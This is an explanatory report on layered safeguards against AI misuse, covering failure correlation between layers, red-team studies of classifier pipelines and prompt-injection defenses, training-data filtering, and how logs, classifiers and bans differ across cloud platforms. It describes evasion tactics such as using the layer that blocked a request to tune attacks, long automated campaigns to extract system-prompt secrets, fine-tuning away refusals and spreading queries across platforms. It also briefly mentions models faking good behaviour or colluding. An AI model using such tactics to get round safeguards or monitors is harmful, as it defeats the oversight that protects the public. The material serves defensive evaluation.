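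Still, an attacker who can get past each layer separately may not get past all of them together. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that an attacker may need a different prompt for each safeguard, and that one safeguard may easily catch a prompt written to pass another. They separate three questions that studies often mix up. The first is whether an attacker can achieve the same harmful goal against each layer with a prompt made for that layer. The second, which the correlation formula describes, is whether a single prompt gets past two layers. The third is what an attacker can achieve against the whole system. Answering the first two doesn't answer the third, so a developer has to test the whole system as it runs.

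### The cost in blocked harmless requests

Each new layer is also another chance to block someone who did nothing wrong. If three independent layers each have a false positive rate of 0.5%, a harmless request gets through only if all three pass it. The share they block is

1 − (1 − 0.005)³ ≈ 1.5%

Out of a million harmless requests, three layers that make mistakes independently block about 15,000, compared with 5,000 for one layer. Ten such layers would block almost 5%. The total is lower when the layers' mistakes overlap, and if all three layers blocked exactly the same harmless requests, it would stay at 0.5%. So a second layer that nearly always agrees with the first blocks few additional harmless requests, but it doesn't add much protection.

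A developer may decide that users will tolerate a total false positive rate of only 0.5%. Three independent layers can then each wrongly block only about 0.17% of harmless requests, so the developer has to make each layer more lenient. Suppose this raises their miss rates from 10% to 15%. With β still at 10%, the three together let through about 1.7% of harmful requests. That is more than the 1.07% that the three stricter layers let through, but far less than the 10% that a single strict layer lets through at the same total false positive rate.

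Two classifiers can work as a single layer if the second checks only what the first passes on. Google DeepMind uses this arrangement to save computation, with a probe sending suspicious traffic to a language model for a more careful check. If the system blocks a request only when both flag it, a harmless request is wrongly blocked only if both make a mistake, but a harmful one gets through if either misses it. If each independently missed 10% of harmful requests, the pair would miss 19%. Developers can limit this by making the first stage sensitive enough to pass on nearly everything that might be harmful, but the second stage still can't catch what the first doesn't send it.

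### Seven alignment techniques and their shared weaknesses

Dung and Mai ask the same question about methods for keeping an AI system from acting against its developers' intentions. This problem differs from misuse, but the methods overlap, since developers also use human and AI ratings to train models to refuse harmful requests.

The comparison covers seven techniques. Two train a model on feedback, one using human raters and the other using an AI. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into pieces for weaker AIs, and a new model learns from the combined result. Representation engineering finds patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and changes them. Scientist AI is a proposed system that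 would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.

For each technique, Dung and Mai judge whether seven conditions could make it fail. Their summary table clears the following techniques:

| Condition that could cause failure | Techniques rated safe from it |
|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost or the loss of performance | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, representation engineering |
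| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Representation engineering, iterated amplification |
| Models learn early to fake good behavior | Debate, Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
| AI systems collude | Human feedback, representation engineering, iterated amplification |
| Narrow training on bad behavior spreads to other behavior | Representation engineering, Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
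| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | Representation engineering, Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
| Good behavior in training carries over badly to new situations | Scientist AI |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are cheap and fit the way developers already train models. They also share five of the seven weaknesses, so a developer who combines all three gets much less protection than three independent methods would provide. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. Together they avoid almost all of the weaknesses, although both could fail if good behavior in training doesn't carry over well to new situations.

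Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it can't provide a value for β because its yes-or-no ratings don't measure how likely a condition is or how often it would actually defeat the technique. Some ratings are also questionable. In their table, Dung and Mai rate iterated amplification as not prone to faked good behavior or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. Their grouping of the three techniques that are easy to combine doesn't depend on those entries. It is the more useful result because the similarities that make these techniques easy to combine also give them shared weaknesses.

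### The case for one strong layer

OscarD noticed that people always praise defense in depth, so looked for its flaws and argued that many weak layers can be worse than one strong one.

When the budget is limited, money and staff that go into a fifth layer can't go into improving the first. A commenter, zeshen, objected that safety engineers don't treat this as a choice. They add a second barrier because even a very good one sometimes fails, and they don't have to weaken the first to do so. OscarD replied that limited resources do force a choice. But concentrating on one layer isn't always better because, as the original post acknowledges, effort on any one layer usually has diminishing returns, and different layers can use people with different skills.

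Several weak layers can protect less than one strong layer if they share weaknesses. Dung and Mai compare one technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten are independent, they all fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, they all fail together 10% of the time, ten times as often as the single technique fails. In the beta-factor model with β = 10%, the ten fail together about 1% of the time, the same as the single technique. At any higher β, the single technique fails less often.

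The third premise concerns the attacker. OscarD argues that a capable enough attacker can get past any number of layers below a certain strength with little extra effort. A company can't stop a state's hackers by installing more ordinary firewalls and antivirus software. Another commenter, Chris Leong, compared this to lining up six children in front of a tank and calling it defense in depth. But OscarD also points out that a weak layer can still delay an attacker, use up resources and raise an alarm. This matters a great deal for an AI developer, because a blocked request can get the attacker banned before they find one that works. Weak layers don't provide this benefit if they all miss the request and record nothing.

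Finally, more layers make a system harder to understand. They can interfere with one another, and the connections between them give an attacker more to exploit. OscarD would prefer one strong, easily checked argument that a superintelligent AI is safe over many vague ones. But such a strong argument is hard to find, and even a convincing one may contain an unnoticed mistake.

The last point is the main weakness of the case against adding layers. The case assumes that a strong layer exists, but the AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. Even if a developer had a layer that missed only 1%, adding an independent one that missed 10% would cut the combined miss rate to 0.1%. The argument is much stronger against adding a fifth classifier built on the same model as the other four. The developer would probably get more protection by spending that money on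 a safeguard that uses different evidence, or on fixing a weakness the four share.

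## What tests of layered safeguards have found

The calculations for layered protection depend on miss rates and correlations that a developer has to measure. Since 2025, several teams have measured them by attacking whole systems and by adding or removing one layer at a time.

### An open pipeline built for testing

The large developers keep the details of their safeguards private, so FAR.AI and the AI Security Institute built a layered system from openly available models and published it. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) describes its three layers. An input classifier scores the request, the model Qwen3-14B answers or refuses, and an output classifier scores the answer. If either score exceeds a threshold, the user gets no answer. The output classifier doesn't receive the request, because the team didn't want text that had fooled the first classifier to reach the second.

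The team tried six models as classifiers. Four of them, including Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard, had been trained for this job. The other two, Qwen3 and Gemma 2, were general language models that the team gave instructions and a few worked examples. To compare them fairly, the team set every pipeline to refuse 15% of harmless requests. The table shows how often one conventional attack, the most effective of three overall, succeeded within 40 attempts.

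| Classifiers around Qwen3-14B | Mixed harmful requests | Clearly harmful weapons requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 99% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 57% | 84% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 47% | 77% |
| WildGuard | 41% | 64% |
| ShieldGemma | 24% | 13% |
| Qwen3 with instructions | 33% | 1% |
| Gemma 2 with instructions | 12% | 0% |

Qwen3-14B complied with almost every weapons request when its refusal training was the only safeguard. All the other pipelines had the same three layers in the same order, but their failure rates on those requests ranged from 0% to 84%. Gemma 2 outperformed ShieldGemma, a classifier Google made by further training the same base model, so a purpose-built classifier isn't necessarily better.

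An attack designed for layered systems then succeeded on 71% of the weapons requests against the Gemma 2 pipeline, where conventional attacks had succeeded on 0%. A version the team developed on a different pipeline succeeded on 33%. Both figures are well below 99%, so the classifiers still gave some protection.

The stronger attack depended on knowing which layer had blocked each attempt. At the time, the API for Claude Opus 4 disclosed this, and users of GPT-5 could work it out. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend making all refusals look alike, for example by having the model write the refusal even when a classifier did the blocking. Response times can also reveal the layer, so they suggest running each request through every stage even after an early one has flagged it, although this uses more computing. They also advise developers to keep their classifiers private and unlike any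 public model, since an attacker can practice on a close copy.

The test favored the defender in one respect, because hardly any real service could refuse 15% of harmless requests. In other respects the pipeline was weaker than a commercial one. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025), the team's plain-language account, notes that the pipeline's models were probably much smaller than those in production and that the team tested only English requests. But McKenzie and colleagues also found vulnerabilities in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking their layers separately, and Anthropic and OpenAI fixed some of them.

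### Why short tests mislead

A developer who tried only the conventional attacks would have thought the Gemma 2 pipeline was nearly perfect at blocking weapons requests. Ending a test too soon can be just as misleading.

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker's text gets a model to disregard its developer's instructions. The team hid three secrets, such as a database access ID, in a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. An automated attacker then sent ten messages a round and adapted to the replies. The defending model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters off, had no defense, one of six single defenses, or one of two combinations. The team scored each leak from 0 to 1, with 0.3 for each secret revealed.

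One of the defenses tested alone places the security rules at both the start and the end of the system prompt. In a 25-round test, its leak rate was 0.4% and its worst score was 0.05, which means no secret got out. When the team let the attacker continue, the worst score reached 0.95 in round 277.

The damage scores stayed near zero for most of each campaign, then jumped to 0.9 or higher in a single round. A short test covers only the rounds before the jump, and its results don't predict it. Every single defense except a filter on the model's output eventually broke, in rounds 39, 49, 84, 247 and 277. Deep and colleagues warn against relying on tests of fewer than 50 to 100 rounds, but even a 100-round test would have missed the last two failures.

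Giving an attacker ten attempts can be enough to change the results of a safeguard test. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) tested two small models with downloadable weights on 300 kinds of harmful request. They first used one fixed prompt for each, as many published tests do. Then they let a second language model make up to ten attempts, revising its prompt each time.

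| Defense | Qwen2.5-7B, fixed prompt | Qwen2.5-7B, ten attempts | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed prompt | Llama-3.1-8B, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Marking the user's text as data | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered defense | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The 9.7% success rate for fixed prompts would rise to about 64% over ten tries if attempts were independent. The attacker reached 45%, more than four times the fixed-prompt rate, and probably fell short of 64% because some requests are hard to get through on any try. Testing only with fixed prompts can also hide which defense is better. On Llama, the safety reminder and the marking looked equally good against fixed prompts, but the marking failed about twice as often as the reminder when the attacker could retry.

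Bayoumi and colleagues also ran a smaller test, on 100 requests, in which they hid the replies from the attacker. The attacker beat the layered defense on Qwen on 41 requests without seeing the replies and on 48 when it could see them. That difference could easily be chance. They conclude that making refusals less informative is unlikely to help much, which seems to contradict FAR.AI's advice. But their attacker had only ten tries, while FAR.AI's ran a much longer automated search that used feedback at every step. Hiding which layer blocked a request probably does little to stop an attacker who makes only a few tries, but it probably helps more against a long search.

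### What a check on the answer adds

An output filter was the only defense that held on its own in the experiment by Deep and colleagues. The filter is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. They report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on the filter, whether it was used alone or with all the other defenses, but they describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would total 30,000.

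Deep and colleagues also removed the filter from the full combination. Most of the remaining defenses relied on the model to obey added instructions, and one screened the attacker's messages before the model received them. This stack leaked in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but its worst leak scored 0.10, while each of its defenses had reached at least 0.9 alone. Since one secret is worth 0.3, no attack on the stack extracted a complete secret that the scoring could detect. They conclude that layering of this kind only limits the damage and can't replace the filter, but judging by these scores, it appears to have prevented most of the damage that mattered.

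The filter's perfect record partly reflects how the team counted leaks. Both the filter and the scoring search replies for matching text, so a reworded or encoded secret would get past the filter and not be counted as a leak. The filter also needs a list of the exact text to block. A developer has such a list for passwords but can't write one for every possible piece of ransomware. Most of the team works for Swept AI, which sells tools for testing AI systems and which the paper recommends. Still, the filter doesn't follow instructions, so an attacker can't instruct it to make an exception, and this advantage may also apply to misuse.

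Bayoumi and colleagues tested a layered defense whose output check covers harmful content in general. Before the model answers, the defense marks the user's text as data and adds a safety reminder. Afterwards, the same model rereads its answer in a new context, without the user's message, and replaces the answer with a refusal if it finds it harmful. The team kept the replaced answers so it could work out what each part of the defense contributed.

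With fixed prompts on Qwen, attacks succeeded 20.3% of the time against the marking alone and 18.3% against both input defenses. Adding the output check lowered the rate to 9.7%, so the check accounted for 8.6 of the 10.6 percentage points gained over marking alone, or about four fifths. On Llama, the rates were 7.0%, 6.0% and 4.0%, so the check accounted for two of the three points. The team did not measure how much each layer contributed against the attacker with ten attempts.

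The second input defense, the reminder, added little because, like the marking, it works only if the model keeps following an added instruction while reading the attacker's text. When the attacker had ten attempts on Qwen, 73% of the requests that got past the marking also got past the reminder. In the output check, the model judges its own work, so the check could fail for the same reason the model did, but it helped because it judged different text. Its value still depended on the model's ability to recognize harm, which may explain why the full defense worked much better on Llama than on Qwen.

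The output check also burdened honest users less than the rest of the defense did. On 250 safe prompts written to resemble harmful ones, the layered defense raised wrongful refusals from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. The output check caused 16 of the 49 wrongful refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama.

### Filtering the training data

Someone who downloads a model can run it without an output check and train it further until it stops refusing. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start, a safeguard meant to withstand both.

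Researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological threats. A keyword search flagged suspicious documents, and in one version of the filter a small classifier reviewed some of them to keep harmless biology in the data. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on biothreat-related text, while earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

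A filtered model can still use dangerous information in its prompt. When the team supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on questions they could not otherwise answer. The team therefore added circuit breaking, a method that alters a trained model so that harmful material disrupts its internal processing. Models with circuit breaking mostly failed to use the passage. But circuit breaking, unlike filtering, quickly wore off when the team trained the models further on harmless encyclopedia text.

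The two methods together resisted a wider range of attacks than either did alone, including some prompts with worked examples and some direct manipulation of the model's activations. No combination withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied passages.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried a third method, training models on false information about biological threats. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

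The tests measured harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, mostly with multiple-choice questions. In the original question set, always choosing the longest answer gave 46% accuracy, so the team removed questions whose answers models could guess without reading the question. The models were also far smaller than current leading ones, and a larger model might infer some of the missing knowledge.

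### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed results for a layered system in commercial use. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which has an input classifier and an output classifier. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a written constitution, and later used the same method for Fable 5. The input classifier can also block attempts to trick the output classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the pair cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to computing costs and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on harmless requests.

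Anthropic then invited the public to try to get past its classifiers and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that 339 people succeeded on the first question, but only four got answers to all eight, after about 50 hours on average. The classifiers Anthropic later deployed were smaller than the ones tested and had a lower target for false positives, so the deployed system may have been easier to beat.

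*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the latest published version of the safeguard, from January 2026, with three earlier designs. Testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

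| Design | Computing cost relative to the first design | Serious vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

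An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the request, so it can recognize a disguised harmful answer that may look innocent to a classifier that sees only the answer. Replacing two classifiers with an exchange classifier cut the rate of serious vulnerabilities by more than half. Some of that reduction may come from using a larger model to read the answers.

FAR.AI, by contrast, hid the request from its output classifier. Seeing the request can help a classifier judge the output, but the attacker's words may also mislead it. Anthropic's results suggest that showing the request works better, at least for a classifier trained as thoroughly as Anthropic's.

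In the final design, a probe monitors the model's activations in every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to an exchange classifier. The system then decides using a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores. Anthropic estimates that this adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of requests. False refusals made up at most that share of traffic, since some of the flagged requests were presumably harmful. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the 0.38% it had published for the first version, but the drop from the 0.073% in the table is only about a third.

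Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design. They found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no attack that answered all eight questions in enough detail. This is a strong result, but the count of vulnerabilities is too small to show how much safer the final design is than the first. If the two were equally vulnerable, the testers should have found about four, and finding only one could be luck. Bounty program testers had also found no universal jailbreak for the design with two exchange classifiers, but outside experts then found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

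The probe and the classifier work well together because they miss different attacks. On about 7,000 earlier jailbreak attempts, pairing the classifier with the probe worked better than pairing it with a second text classifier, even though a second classifier takes far more compute than a probe. The probe's scores also correlated less with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores did with each other. All three were trained on the same kind of examples, so the difference probably comes from the probe using activations instead of text.

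The probe acts as a gate. Bayoumi and colleagues used one in an early version of their own defense, where a classifier decided which requests needed extra protection. It missed 116 of 300 harmful requests, which accounted for 73% of all successful attacks, and the researchers removed it. Anthropic's gate is much more cautious, passing on about 110 times as much traffic for further checks as the system finally refuses.

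Anthropic backs up its classifiers by finding and fixing jailbreaks. In one test it trained a classifier on variations of earlier attacks, and the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, although deploying it could take days. The new classifier also raised the rate of wrongful blocking on a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

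### The number of layers and their independence

One layer can provide most of the protection in a stack of many safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model. Without them, an automated attack succeeded 74% of the time. A guard classifier on its own cut this to 3%, another safeguard cut it to 65%, and the other five made no measurable difference. Those five may still have caused the model to refuse harmless requests. The full stack wrongly refused 83% of harmless test prompts, more than the 60% predicted from measurements of single layers.

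Even the most effective layer, a guard classifier, worked well against only some attacks. A second kind of attack got past it 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search effort. Another filter blocked every prompt from one kind of attack and none from another. A developer who tests against only one kind of attack could therefore keep the wrong layers.

Yang provides the most direct comparison between similar and different layers. The two AI judges with a β of about 46% missed 5.2% of dangerous actions when used together. When Yang replaced one of the judges with 174 fixed text rules, the pair missed 1.3%, almost exactly what the product rule predicts. This was despite the rules missing 13.4% on their own, more than either judge did.

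Yang also calculates how many independent layers of the same average quality would match each pair's performance. By the stricter of two ways of counting misses, two judges perform like about 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and the rules plus a judge perform like about 1.9 to 2.1. Improving one layer doesn't always improve the whole system. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule set's miss rate fell by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that the panels of three judges had missed.

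Together, the experiments suggest that the benefit of a new layer depends more on what it examines than on how many layers already exist. Layers that reread the answer, monitored the model's activations or applied fixed rules added a lot of protection, while a second instruction to the same model or a second AI judge added much less. This is an inference from separate experiments, most of which used small models. None of them varied the number of layers while keeping the layers' quality and correlation fixed.

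Layers that work in similar ways can also be useful. Deep and colleagues stacked instructions and screening on one model. Each failed alone, but when they were combined, the scoring detected no leaked secrets in a run of 5,000 attacks. A layer that works differently from the others still has to be effective. Yang's rules missed 52.9% of the actions they should have caught in an unfamiliar field, even though no attacker had studied the rules.

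## What happens to safeguards when a model is offered through a third party

The teams that ran these tests attacked complete systems or deliberately removed layers to measure their effect. When another company offers a model, layers can be lost by accident. Whether a layer remains in place depends mainly on where it is located.

### Safeguards in the weights, the serving software and the account

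Refusal training goes wherever the model's weights go, and so do the effects of filtering dangerous material out of the training data.

Classifiers and probes are part of the software that serves the model, so each host has to set them up. A probe needs the model's activations, which only the company running the model can access. A deployer that reaches the model through an API receives only text, so it can add its own classifier but not a probe.

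Identity checks, log review and bans require some company to know who is sending the requests, keep a record of them and be able to cut the sender off. These safeguards are the easiest to lose when a third party sells access to a model, because the third party usually takes over the account relationship with the user.

| Channel | In the weights | In the serving software | In the account relationship |
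|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's app | Refusal training | Developer's classifiers and probes | Developer has an account for each user, keeps logs and can ban |
| Developer's API | Refusal training | Developer's classifiers and probes | Developer knows the customer, who may be serving other people; some customers have arranged for no logs |
| Cloud platform | Refusal training, unless fine-tuning has weakened it | The developer's, the cloud company's or both | Usually with the cloud company |
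| Deployer's product | Refusal training, under the deployer's instructions | Those of the API or cloud behind the product, plus any the deployer adds | Deployer knows the end user; the developer or cloud company knows the deployer |
| Open weights hosted by another company | Refusal training, unless someone has altered the weights | Whatever the host installs and the customer leaves on | With the host; the developer has none |

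### Who does what on the large cloud platforms

Either the developer or the cloud company may run a model offered on a cloud platform, and Microsoft has both arrangements in Foundry, its service for AI models. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic operates Claude there even when the model runs on Microsoft's machines, and Anthropic's own safety systems flag content for its staff to review. Fable and Mythos run only on Anthropic's infrastructure, although the customer pays through Microsoft. Microsoft also describes Anthropic as the company that operates the model and processes the data.

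Microsoft runs nearly all the safeguards for the OpenAI models it hosts. It filters requests and answers as they arrive, looks for patterns of abuse, has employees review flagged material, and can throttle or suspend a customer. Microsoft says that OpenAI cannot access the prompts and that the hosted models do not interact with any service OpenAI operates.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells Claude in two ways with similar names. According to AWS, Anthropic runs the product called Claude Platform on AWS, while AWS runs Claude on Amazon Bedrock. Model makers cannot access the AWS accounts where Bedrock runs their models. Google Cloud also has two versions of Claude, one managed by Anthropic and one by Google.

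The table shows the division of duties in late 2026, with the Google-managed version of Claude.

| Model and platform | Runs the model | Live classifiers | Logs | Can cut off a customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic; Microsoft's role not specified |
| Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock | AWS | Anthropic's apply; operator not specified | AWS keeps all traffic and reviews flagged traffic | AWS |
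| Claude Fable 5 on Google Cloud | Google | Anthropic's filters come with the model | Google keeps all traffic; accounts of Anthropic's access conflict | Google |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock | AWS | Not specified | AWS keeps flagged traffic | AWS |
| OpenAI's flagship models on Google Cloud | Google | Not specified | Google keeps all traffic | Google |

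The documentation is least clear about real-time classifiers. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which sets the rules for its most capable models, says that these rules "follow the model" to every platform and that Anthropic's real-time classifiers apply to all traffic. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* distinguishes Google's own filter, which checks images in requests for child sexual abuse, from the safety filters that Anthropic ships with its models. This suggests that Google receives Anthropic's classifiers with the model and runs both. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* mentions traffic flagged by classifiers, but doesn't say whose classifiers they are or whether they also block anything.

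*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) stated that the company's real-time classifiers were consistent across third-party environments, but that log monitoring and jailbreak fixes had "some technical implementation differences". Anthropic documents how each partner's environment meets its standard but keeps that document internal for confidentiality reasons, so outsiders can't tell how large the differences are.

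The arrangement for logs changed when Fable 5 came to Bedrock in June 2026. To use the model, customers had to let AWS send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic, which kept them for 30 days and could have people review them. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), this angered customers because the data had stayed inside AWS with every earlier model on Bedrock, and many companies had chosen the platform for that reason. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued that Bedrock without this guarantee was just Anthropic's own service with fewer features.

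AWS now keeps the Fable 5 data itself, has its own staff review flagged traffic, and does not share the stored data with model makers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* also says that the data stays in AWS, and that data on Google Cloud stays there. But Google Cloud tells customers that Anthropic requires them to share Fable 5 prompts and answers for abuse monitoring, and in July Google Cloud said this sharing happens in real time. Google's instructions may be out of date, or Anthropic may mean only that the stored copy stays with Google.

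Keeping the logs in separate places protects customers' privacy but makes an attack spread across platforms harder to notice. If an attacker splits 60 questions evenly among Anthropic's app, Foundry and Bedrock, Anthropic has a record of 40 and AWS has the other 20. In April 2026, AWS said it might share anonymized classifier statistics with model makers. Model makers could use these to detect a new kind of attack, but not to trace it to a person.

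Bans have the same limitation. AWS, Google and Microsoft can each suspend their own customers, but a suspension on Bedrock does not by itself close an account with Anthropic. AWS's documentation doesn't specify whether Anthropic can have a single Bedrock customer removed, but Anthropic can have a whole model withdrawn. On June 12, three days after Fable 5's release, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke every user's access because of the US export control directive, as InfoQ reported.

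### The deployer's instructions

The deployer normally writes the system prompt, which can make the model safer. For example, an instruction to discuss only appointments gives a clinic's assistant one more reason to refuse a request for ransomware.

A deployer's instructions can also undermine refusal training. Suppose a company sells a security tool and tells the model that every user is a verified professional who needs complete answers. This may be true of a hospital's network administrator, but the model is told the same thing about an attacker who gets a login. A company that accepts any email address can also send the same instructions as one that vets its users carefully.

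### Many end users behind one account

Suppose a deployer has 50,000 users who together send two million requests a month through one account. One of them is an attacker who sends 250 requests, and a classifier flags 200. That record would stand out on a personal account, but those 200 requests are only 0.01% of the deployer's traffic. Anthropic's latest published classifiers flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic in testing, which at this volume would be about 1,000 requests a month. The attacker would raise the account's flagged requests from about 1,000 to about 1,200.

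Even if the developer or cloud company notices the attack, it can't easily act against one person. Suspending the account would cut off 49,999 other people, so the practical step is to ask the deployer to find the attacker, who can keep working until the deployer acts. AWS holds its customers responsible for what their end users enter. If it detects a possible violation, it may email the address on the account to ask for information, and it may suspend a customer who doesn't reply.

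### Brief logs or none

Without logs, a company can't spot misuse that is visible only across many requests. Anthropic gives the example of attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. A classifier may block 299 variations and miss the 300th, and the company would have no record connecting that one to the others.

How long anyone keeps the traffic depends on the model and the platform. Google Cloud logs all traffic to Fable and OpenAI's flagship models for up to 30 days, but by default it does not log prompts to other partner models or to open models. Google may keep suspicious prompts to its own ordinary Gemini models for up to 90 days, but customers who have signed a master agreement with Google Cloud are exempt by default. Google both develops Gemini and owns the cloud, so this gap comes from the contract rather than from a third party's involvement.

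For OpenAI's closed models, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged. This intrudes less on customers than keeping all traffic would, but it makes log review depend on the classifier. If the classifier misses a harmful request, the log review that was supposed to catch such mistakes misses it too.

Customers with sensitive data can often avoid logging. On Microsoft's cloud, approved customers can turn off storage and human review of their OpenAI traffic, though automated checks may continue. Microsoft acknowledges that it may then detect abuse less accurately. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, OpenAI has to approve each request to turn off logging for its flagship models before Google does so. Customers who already have approval on OpenAI's own API have to apply again.

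Anthropic has tried to keep monitoring for misuse while letting customers hold the data. In September 2026, its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that lets customers store the logs in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated tools search the logs for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before, according to The Stack.

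This should work well if the attacker is a rogue employee or has stolen a password, because the customer wants to catch him. If the customer itself is the attacker, it receives the warning about its own misuse. Large banks and hospitals are unlikely to be attackers, so the design depends on Anthropic choosing eligible customers carefully. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable without stored logs on Bedrock through December 31, 2026. Anthropic still applies its live classifiers to their traffic and can withdraw the arrangement if they misuse it.

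Keeping logs for thirty days may also be too short. Anthropic expects someone seeking help with a biological weapon to need dozens of questions over weeks or months. If they spread 60 questions evenly over four months, the logs never hold more than about 15 of them.

### Filters that customers can adjust

Cloud companies sell filters that customers can set for themselves. On Microsoft's cloud, all customers can choose how severe content must be before the filters for OpenAI's models act, but they must register to make further changes. AWS offers Bedrock Guardrails, optional filters that work with any model. AWS says they block up to 88% of harmful content, which means they miss at least 12%.

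Some customers have good reasons to adjust a model's safeguards. AWS mentions police analysts who read threatening messages and health workers who process notes about patients in crisis. A strict filter would block much of their work.

An adjustable filter protects only against people who don't control its settings. A deployer can turn on a strict filter for everyone who uses its product, but an attacker with his own cloud account can choose the most lenient setting available or leave an optional filter off. To stop a malicious customer, the platform needs safeguards the customer can't change, such as the live classifiers that Anthropic applies to Fable.

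### Late fixes and old models

When a developer fixes a jailbreak in its own app, the fix still has to reach every other place where the model runs. According to AWS, new product features arrive on Claude Platform on AWS the same day as on Anthropic's API, while their arrival on Bedrock depends on AWS's schedule. AWS does not specify whether updates to the safety classifiers are also delayed on Bedrock. If a fix reached a cloud platform ten days after it reached the app, anyone who knew the jailbreak could still use it on that platform during those ten days.

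Old models can also stay available longer on some platforms. Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* notes that Google sets its own retirement dates, which can differ from Anthropic's. Google still offers Claude Opus 4, a May 2025 model that Anthropic lists as deprecated. An older model has older refusal training but is also less capable, which limits what an attacker gains by using it.

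### Fine-tuning by customers

Some platforms let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. Fine-tuning changes the weights and can weaken the safeguards in them. This may happen by accident, as when circuit breaking wore off during further training on harmless text.

Fine-tuning does not change the classifiers around the model, so they become more important. A probe becomes less dependable because it was trained on the original model's activations, and the fine-tuned model's activations may differ.

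Microsoft tests fine-tuned models for harmful answers and records only whether each one is fit to deploy. In April 2026, AWS said that it might run its abuse classifiers on fine-tuned models too, and that it might charge for a fine-tuning job even if the resulting model failed its automated tests. Tests like these can detect a model whose refusals have plainly weakened, but they are less likely to detect one that has changed only on a topic they don't cover.

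### Open-weight models on another company's servers

OpenAI publishes the weights of some models, including gpt-oss-120b, and any company with suitable hardware can host them. OpenAI then has no logs or accounts for the people using the hosted model, and runs no classifiers on their requests. The host could provide all of these safeguards, but it often provides fewer than it does for closed models. For example, AWS stores flagged traffic to OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock but exempts gpt-oss-120b.

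The exemption is understandable, since anyone who wants to avoid the logs can download the model and run it privately. But running a model of this size takes expensive hardware and some skill. Users of a hosted copy need neither, and the host can require an account check and run a classifier.

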